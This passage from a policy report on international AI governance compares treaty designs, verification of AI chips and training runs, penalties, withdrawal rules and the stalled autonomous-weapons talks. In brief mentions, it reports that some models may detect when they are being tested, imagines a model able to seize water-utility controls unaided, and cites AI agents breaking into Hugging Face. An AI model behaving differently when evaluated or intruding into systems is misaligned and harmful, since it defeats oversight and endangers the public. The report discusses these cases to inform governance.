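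Governments run WAICO through a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but the rule does not provide for campaigners, unions or researchers. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 says China prefers bodies run by states to multi-stakeholder ones. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS notes that little is known about WAICO's funding and suspects the organisation mostly repackages projects China already runs with individual countries.

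WAICO works outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended its launch. He said there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His objection applies even more strongly to an Executive Council with two members.

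Graylin sees WAICO as an attempt to compete with the UN but thinks its programme complements the UN's plans for sharing skills and computing power. He therefore recommends that Western governments seek observer status instead of boycotting it. This seems sensible, because observers could influence technical standards while giving up little. But, as Blablová points out, WAICO could also give China a reliable group of supporters in UN debates. This would matter if those countries later voted together in treaty talks.

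### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Tasks | Members | Voting rule | Power over companies | Role for experts | Role for the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four institutions (Ho and colleagues) | Assessment, standards, research, access | States; companies join the Collaborative | Left open | Indirect, through national rules | Lead the Commission and the Safety Project | No seat in decisions |
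| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Standards, audits of regulators | States | Left to states; ICAO's council needs two-thirds for standards | Indirect, through regulators and trade | Help write standards and audit states | None of its own |
| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Benefits, risks, shared decisions | States | Each state decides whether to join a protocol | Depends on the protocol | Advise the parties | Inclusive decisions are an aim, without a fixed mechanism |
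| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Caps, approvals, research limits | Open to all states, led by the US and China | Veto for each Council member | Direct inspection and prohibition | Staff the Technical Body | None, though whistleblowers can report breaches |
| WAICO | Capacity building, technical standards | 38 founding states in November 2026 | The Council decides | None among its stated functions | Possible through working groups | None |

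States must choose between majority voting and unanimity, and decide whether every member gets the same number of votes, as Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* explains. Giving more votes to countries with more computing power would reassure the United States and China, even if neither could block a decision alone. But smaller countries would have to accept having fewer votes.

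The public has the weakest role in every row. This is most problematic for the superintelligence agreement, which Scher and colleagues present as a way to carry out the 2025 call for a prohibition. That call made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition, but the agreement's governing bodies consist of governments and technical staff, so the public would have no formal way to give or refuse consent. Any of these organisations could reserve places for elected representatives of the public, as the Escazú Agreement does, or have a citizens' assembly examine a major decision before its council votes.

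### One incident under two designs

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over a water utility's control systems without human help. The company's home country has joined the international organisation, and utilities in dozens of other countries use the same control systems.

Under certification, the company would tell its national regulator, provided national law required it to. The regulator could block the release that day. The International AI Organization would have no authority over the company, so other governments might learn of the danger only if the regulator chose to warn them. If the regulator did nothing, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, but only after discovering the failure. A round of ICAO audits that began in 2005 took six years. Even if auditors noticed the failure at once, other countries would probably need months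 to impose trade restrictions, and by then the company could have released the model.

Under the superintelligence agreement, the outcome would depend on how much computing power the company had used. Suppose the training run took 5 × 10^23 operations, which is below the prohibited scale but needs approval. The authorities would already know about the run and would have inspectors at the data centre. If the company, an inspector or a whistleblower reported the test result, the Technical Body could hear of it within a day and withdraw its approval for further training.

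Stopping other companies from building a similar model would be harder. The Executive Council might have to lower the threshold, and either the United States or China could refuse. If the company were American, the US government would be voting on a rule that hurt its own industry. The two governments might agree within a week or never. They would also have reasons to keep the discovery secret, because it could be useful as a weapon. The countries whose water supply was at risk would have no seat on the Council.

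If the company had used fewer than 10^22 operations, it would not have needed approval, and the authorities might never have known about the model. Certification could handle that case better, because a national regulator can require companies to test for dangerous abilities in models of any size.

Both designs would benefit from a duty to warn every member within 24 hours, similar to the deadline in the health regulations. The warning could describe the vulnerable equipment without explaining how the model attacked it. Issuing it would require much less trust than a joint decision to stop training, and utilities could start protecting themselves while governments argued about the model.

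### One strong body or several?

A single organisation makes it easier to trade limits for benefits. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarises, states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and withholding essential inputs from countries that stayed outside. If a different organisation managed each part, a government could collect the benefits from one and ignore the limits set by another. A single body would also suit small countries, which cannot afford to send expert delegations to five separate meetings.

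Some of an international AI organisation's tasks would conflict if one body did them all. An organisation that licensed AI systems would have a reason to play down dangers in systems it had already approved. Companies would be less honest in their incident reports if the same office could fine them. Officials in charge of sharing AI would want to show that it had reached many users, which might make them careless about what they shared. Separate bodies would avoid these conflicts. If a major power left one of them, the others could also continue.

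Governments have tried to create a single dominant body for a dangerous technology before. After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve US dominance.

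Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids part of that problem by giving China an equal place on the Council and requiring the United States to give up its lead. But India, Brazil and the EU countries could object, much as the Soviet Union did, that others would control a technology they wanted to develop. Hatz reports a similar criticism, that proposals relying on a club of advanced states may deepen global inequality.

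Concentrated power would be dangerous even if every state had a vote. An organisation that enforced a strict cap would know where the world's AI chips were, which laboratories used them and what researchers were working on. Governments could use the restrictions on research against scientists they disliked. The leading powers might also exempt their own armies while denying AI to everyone else. Secrecy would make such abuse harder to detect. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can also badly damage an organisation's own deliberations.

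The strongest argument for accepting this danger is that a weak organisation might fail to prevent a catastrophe. Its force depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which experts dispute, and on whether less intrusive measures would work. The argument therefore justifies emergency powers better than it justifies permanent control over research.

States could limit these powers by dividing them among one body that assesses the danger, another that issues licences, and an independent tribunal that hears appeals. Emergency orders could also expire automatically. In the water utility case, the Technical Body might stop work on the model for 30 days on its own authority, and extending the order would then require a two-thirds majority of all parties. This would prevent a single government from blocking the first response, and stop officials from keeping the ban in place simply because nobody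 had reviewed it. However, a dangerous project could resume if the parties failed to agree in time.

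## How would compliance be checked and enforced?

Outside trade and finance, treaties have mostly had no measurable effect in the direction governments intended, according to the first systematic review of the evidence. Penalties for breaking the rules were the only design feature that seemed to help. In an AI treaty, penalties would depend on verification, which means checking whether parties do what the treaty requires. Inspectors could begin some of that checking now, but much of the necessary technology is unfinished.

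### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, published the review in 2022. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier.

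The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade flows, so the team put every result on a common scale:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. A large z therefore means a study found a clear effect, though the effect may still be small.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

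For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, defined as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose, was associated with better results. Examples include financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body. This finding weakens the case for AI proposals that rely on reporting and transparency alone. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, included a plan to compare enforcement mechanisms, so the team probably did not pick this result out of many after seeing the data.

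Governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept. If they accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, the penalties will look effective without changing anything. Political scientists have debated this problem in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions. Jana von Stein pointed out that the countries that accepted the rule were not a random sample. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed but denied that the rule was therefore ineffective. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, because a government that joins to deal with a serious problem may look worse than one that never had the problem.

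It is also hard to measure what a treaty prevented, because a war or AI catastrophe that never happened leaves no event to count. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers may not have studied some treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit. The review is therefore weak evidence that any particular treaty failed, but it is a good reason for AI negotiators to write the penalties into the treaty text rather than leave them for later.

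Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to have more effect than those from larger ones, perhaps because large groups working by consensus weaken the text to accommodate everyone. Effects were largest when researchers measured them at signing rather than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier suspects that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, since they attract news coverage and often involve civil society. If so, public involvement might improve compliance as well as legitimacy, but nobody has tested that directly.

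### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they let inspectors into their data centres. Most methods that need less access required years of further work. The table gives the paper's estimates as of November 2024.

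| What to check | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location of chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Available, given access | Chips that nobody declared |
| Location of chips | Chips report their own position | At least two years away | Someone could extract a chip's secret key and fake its position |
| Size of training runs | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Not ready | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
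| Size of training runs | Limits on data links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and monitoring |
| Model evaluations | Tests inside a sealed part of the chip | Basic versions expected soon | May not withstand a determined state; the tests themselves are immature |
| Almost anything | Whistleblowers and interviews | Strong precedent | Depends on people being willing to talk |

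Checking would start with chips, because a frontier AI system needs thousands of them and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Each country would declare its data centres and keep a register of the chips inside. Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

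1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

Sampling works well for chips on the register, but it cannot reveal unregistered ones. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. A lost chip is hard to find because it looks much like any other computer part. A very large secret data centre, with more than 50,000 chips, might be detected, but a country could spread its chips over many small sites and train one system across all of them.

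Inspectors would then have to work out what the declared chips had been doing. One method is to add up all the computing time available and subtract the work they can confirm. A centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed 95 per cent of the work, the remaining 5 per cent would be 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is above the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. They would have to confirm more than 96 per cent to rule out a breach, and even more if a secret run could last several months or use several centres.

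It may be easier to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a system together must exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions in text. A treaty could require data centres to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the company's code.

To check a model evaluation, inspectors need to know that the company has given them the system it uses, and the company needs to know that the inspectors cannot copy it. A sealed processing area on the chip could address both needs by running only code that both sides had approved. This would show that the test was genuine, but the results could still be misleading because, as the UN AI Panel has warned, some models may detect when they are being tested.

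People can report things that no instrument would pick up, such as a plan to move chips next month. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to interview a good share of them. But employees in authoritarian countries would take a much greater risk by speaking, so this method could expose breaches more often in open societies. A treaty could reduce the imbalance by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

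Progress in algorithms creates the largest gap in monitoring. According to estimates cited by Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. After three years at that rate, a single H100 could do what 27 could do at the start, which is more than the limit was meant to allow. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers, unless the treaty also slowed research on algorithms.

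### How nuclear inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for AI inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors visit, measure the material, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. Much of this is bookkeeping, since the material at a plant should equal what it received minus what it used or sent away.

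If the figures are inconsistent, the agency asks for an explanation and can request further access. Its board of 35 countries decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement and, if so, reports the breach to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply.

Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. After that programme was discovered in 1991, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found that the country's plutonium declaration did not match their samples, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate, but did not impose broad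 sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. Governments already had the evidence but disagreed about what to do, so better instruments would not have shortened the 13-year delay.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the studies in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The files of a trained model have no nuclear equivalent. Inspectors who find stolen uranium can lock it up again, but they cannot know how many other copies of a stolen model exist. Private companies also dominate AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. States have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

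The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons without the full inspections that other members accept. An AI treaty that exempted the leading developers in the same way would miss most of the risk. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent for inspections, because each side inspected the other. Hatz reports that Hickey drew a lesson from the two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that permitted and forbidden systems should be easy to tell apart. Slow links between groups of chips would do this for AI, because an inspector could see at a glance that the hardware was unsuitable for a large training run.

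Baker is more optimistic than most. He argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. That seems right for large training runs in the next few years, but his argument becomes less convincing as algorithms improve and dangerous systems need fewer chips.

### Penalties and lost benefits

When a company breaks the rules, its own government can fine or prosecute it under national law. The treaty's penalties apply when the government ignores the violation or is itself responsible. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then let countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. That wording is broad enough to include sabotage or military force, so negotiators would need to specify who could authorise each step.

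The UN Security Council is a poor choice for punishing violations of an AI treaty, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto any penalty against themselves. World Trade Organization rulings are much harder to block. Members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, object. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to restrict trade with it. But even automatic penalties depend on members continuing to staff the body that applies them. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear appeals.

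An AI treaty could make small penalties automatic and leave large ones to a vote. A country that refused an inspection might lose its vote at the next meeting and its right to import advanced chips after 30 days, unless two-thirds of the parties voted to block these penalties. The other parties would not have to agree on a penalty first, and the country's allies would have to gather the votes to stop it.

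The penalty in Trager and colleagues' certification plan is loss of market access. This also hurts the countries that impose it, because their hospitals and banks may depend on the models they would be cutting off. Governments will be reluctant to disrupt their own public services, so they would need alternative suppliers before they could credibly threaten the penalty.

Parties could also withdraw rewards. Simsek and a co-author at the University of Hamburg argue that scholars have concentrated on penalties and neglected rewards as a reason for states to comply. For AI, the reward could be access to shared data centres for permitted uses. Access is easier to withdraw than chips, because an operator can close an account in a day but cannot easily recover hardware already exported. Losing access would put little pressure on the United States and the most on countries with little computing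 power of their own, which are also the least able to build a dangerous system.

Finke therefore assumes that reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply. He also describes a more favourable possibility, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key, which would be far quicker than sanctions. However, a government could threaten to withhold its key in an unrelated dispute, and no army would want to rely on computers that a rival could switch off. Keys that work only when several parties act together, and only on chips used for training, would reduce both problems.

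### What happens when a party leaves

A party that does not want to comply may prefer to leave. Exit rules in the treaties Finke surveyed vary widely.

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, after which the treaty ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, then left in 2003 |
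| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Twelve months, or longer if the party is at war | Nobody has left |

Several arms control treaties let a party leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party itself judges whether they have, so the condition mainly forces it to give reasons in public. Other states can reject those reasons. Many still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their refusal did not bring inspectors back to the country.

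For an AI treaty, the notice period might be the only time other countries had to react. Suppose a departing country has 100,000 H100 chips in monitored data centres. Together they could perform about 10^20 operations a second, so once the treaty stopped applying they would pass Scher and colleagues' limit in less than three hours:

10^24 ÷ 10^20 = 10,000 seconds

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If the parties dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the safe uses of AI in the meantime. A less drastic rule would keep inspectors in place throughout the notice period and require the departing country to return any chips it received as a benefit of membership.

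The remaining parties would also have to decide whether to stay bound. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. A secret frontier AI project could well meet that test. Article 62 allows a party to leave because circumstances have changed, but sets a higher bar. Finke thinks the most likely case would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Leaving does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches, so a country caught cheating could not escape a penalty by withdrawing.

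Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which parties could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. During that term a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A fixed term makes joining less daunting, but developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend the final year preparing a surge of training. The parties could discourage this by making extension automatic unless a majority voted against it. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

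### Secret evidence and public scrutiny

Inspections produce information that nobody can safely publish in full. A detailed list of data centres would help saboteurs, and a description of a company's training methods would help its competitors. But if only governments see the evidence, the public cannot tell whether an accusation is true or whether officials have ignored a breach by an ally.

Events before the 2003 invasion of Iraq show why independent findings should be public. The United States said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March the IAEA's director told the Security Council, in an open meeting, that inspectors had found no evidence of this. The statement did not prevent the war, but it let people outside government compare the American claim with the inspectors' findings, which turned out to be right.

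The IAEA publishes a yearly statement of its conclusions but sends the detailed report behind it only to governments. An AI treaty body could publish much more without exposing secrets.

| Information | Who could see it |
| --- | --- |
| Number of inspections, and any refusals or delays, by country | Everyone, within weeks |
| Total computing power declared by each country, rounded | Everyone, once a year |
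| Findings of a breach, with reasons and how each party voted | Everyone, with secret details removed |
| Exact sites, camera footage and chip serial numbers | Inspectors and cleared auditors |
| Model files and training methods | Nobody outside the company, except through sealed tests |
| Names of whistleblowers | A separate protection office |

Refusals to admit inspectors are the most useful information to publish. Publishing them reveals no technical secrets, and it lets voters and journalists ask their government why it kept inspectors out.

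Somebody independent would have to examine the rest. Hatz describes proposals for domestic AI regulation in which private firms audit a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body runs the most safety-critical model evaluations itself. Internationally, the treaty could appoint a small group of security-cleared auditors who do not work for the inspectorate, a government or an AI company. They would read a random sample of secret files each year and report publicly on whether the evidence supported the inspectors' conclusions. Parliaments already oversee their intelligence services in a similar way. In the United Kingdom, a parliamentary committee reads secret material and publishes reports with sensitive passages removed.

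The weak point of the British system is that the prime minister can decide which passages to remove. A government accused of breaking a treaty would have a motive to call everything secret. The treaty could instead let the auditors publish a summary after 60 days, leaving out only passages that an independent judge found would expose a site, a source or a method. The government would have to defend each deletion it wanted, and the public would at least know how many were made.

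## Can a treaty be made if a major power refuses?

Governments can write a treaty without a major power only if the rules of the talks allow it. A November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva required consensus, so Russian objections were enough to stop it from opening treaty negotiations that most governments there wanted.

### Autonomous weapons before the conference

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. The parties last agreed to a new ban in 1995, on blinding lasers, though they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

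From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a possible text on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), published on the last day of the talks, reported that the United States and Russia had opposed much of the draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that the two countries also had safeguards on ethics and oversight removed.

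Many governments still thought the text was good enough to start from. More than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's work, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference open negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

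### The dispute over observers

Russia had contested the role of observers for years. In 2022 civil society groups had to leave the parties' annual meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*. In 2023 Russia argued that observers should speak only in informal sessions, according to Varella and Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* (2023). The whole meeting then took place informally, and governments negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The same thing happened in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). By the end of 2025 the parties were struggling to find anyone to chair the 2026 conference, according to Reaching Critical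 Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia said it would accept an agenda only if all observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Two smaller meetings, on mines and unexploded munitions, ended without adopting an agenda. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, although it opposed the rules that most observers wanted.

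On 16 November Russia also blocked the agenda of the main conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Governments got round the objection by continuing informally, but Russia kept out observers, including the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico). UN Web TV had shown the opening session, but the talks were no longer shown after Russia blocked the agenda.

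### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Delegates settled the final wording in a closed room. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter, and some of his details come from delegates talking in corridors, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

| Time | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 |
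| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
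| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia argued publicly that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

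Other governments resisted less openly. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

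The expert group, whose previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", now has until 2028 to draft the whole instrument. The parties will decide only afterwards, by consensus, whether it should be binding, so Russia and the United States can each still block both the text and its legal force. The conference's Swiss president and his government called the result a "significant step forward". A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) was less optimistic, saying that military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

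### The arithmetic of consensus

Consensus among 128 governments is hard to reach even when nearly all of them are willing. Suppose each independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text. The chance that all of them accept is:

0.99^128 ≈ 28 per cent

Each government would need to be about 99.5 per cent likely to accept just to make the overall chance even.

Governments do not decide independently, though. The 27 EU countries coordinate, small states often follow an ally, and few governments want to be the only one objecting. Drafters also revise the text until reluctant governments can accept it. Agreement is therefore more likely than the formula implies. If the 128 parties behaved like ten blocs, each with a 99 per cent chance of accepting, all ten would accept about 90 per cent of the time.

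Governments also differ in how likely they are to agree, and this matters more. If 127 are certain to agree and one has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that all 128 agree is 5 per cent. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Another 20 states would have made no difference unless they included Russia and the United States.

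A consensus rule also hides how many governments object. Once Russia had blocked a proposal, other governments that opposed it did not need to object. A vote would have forced the United Kingdom or Japan to support the proposal, oppose it or abstain, and their own voters and parliaments could have seen which they chose.

### The United States and China on AI in general

Russia would have much less power over a treaty on frontier AI, because the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

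The United States and China set out their positions on 23 September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting and argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said governments could talk about AI but must not let the talks turn into "global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

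China's stance fits its support for oversight within the UN and its founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization. For now, China also risks little by endorsing global oversight, because it can expect another government to block it. Its real position will be clearer when somebody proposes inspections of Chinese data centres.

The same week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. US officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

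An incident channel between the United States and China doesn't limit what either country builds, but it suggests that the US government objects more to global institutions than to arrangements with China. If so, negotiators may get further by asking the two countries for a specific mutual promise than by asking the United States to accept a new UN body.

### Voting, or going elsewhere

Governments that expect a veto can take their text to a forum that decides by vote. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, did this in 2013. In March, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. A few days later, its supporters put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with China and Russia among the 23 abstentions. China joined in 2020, but Russia never has. The United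 States signed and later said it would not ratify.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this once they have a text. If all 128 parties to the convention voted at a conference, a two-thirds majority would be 86 votes. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted would exceed that, but some were only open to negotiating, and some may not be parties. The 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate are just over half of the 128.

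A new forum could also include more countries, since more than 60 UN members have not joined the weapons convention. The General Assembly has held informal talks in New York that were open to states outside the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots. After the dispute over observers, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process", modelled on the landmine ban and the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. Governments that convene such a process write its rules, so they could guarantee observers a seat from the start.

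If willing countries negotiate a treaty without the reluctant powers, those powers can call it illegitimate because they had no part in drafting it, and their allies may stay out too. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons passed with 122 votes, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty has not removed any of these weapons, though it may have made them less respectable.

### Starting with a few states

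The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom settled the text of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks. The treaty ended most nuclear testing above ground, and more than 100 other countries later joined it. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty was still useful because the countries that did most of the testing had written it.

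For frontier AI, the matching group is the United States and China. Two governments can also keep a text short and change it quickly. But they distrust each other, and every limit would need inspections that expose something one of them wants to hide. The incident channel is a modest way to start, because the officials who staff it would at least get to know their counterparts.

A coalition without either power would cover at most about 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest supercomputers, but it would have other kinds of leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and AI companies want customers in Europe and Asia. The 21 national leaders who called for mandatory testing in September could make testing a condition of selling AI in their countries.

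But such a condition applies to products on sale, and dangerous systems may cause harm before anyone sells them. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A European rule on market access would have applied to them only if it covered everything a company builds or tests, anywhere in the world. Companies might accept such a rule to keep selling in Europe, or they might sell older models there and develop the newest ones under looser rules at home.

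### Waiting until enough states join

A threshold for entry into force can reassure a government that it will not be bound while its rivals are free, but it can also give one rival a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. India objected to this rule, among other things, and blocked the text in August 1996 in a forum that required consensus. The General Assembly adopted the same text by vote the next month, which bypassed India's block but left the ratification rule unchanged. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force.

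The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It did not list specific countries that had to ratify. The United States, which had 36 per cent of those emissions, pulled out in 2001. The remaining countries could then reach the threshold only if Russia, which had 17 per cent, ratified. Russia did so in late 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

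If an AI treaty counted shares of computing power, the choice of threshold would decide who has a veto. On the UN AI Panel's figures of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, the options would be:

- At 25 per cent or less, the treaty could take effect without the United States, although at exactly 25 per cent it would need every other country in the count.
- Above 25 and up to 85 per cent, it would need the United States but could do without China.
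- Above 85 per cent, it would need both.

Drafters who want both powers bound at once would have to let either one block the treaty from taking effect. They could limit the harm from a refusal by bringing the treaty into force in two stages. Duties to report incidents and fund safety research could begin after 20 ratifications, while limits on training would wait until both powers had ratified. The willing countries would then already have a working institution, with staff and rules, if a reluctant power later decided to join.

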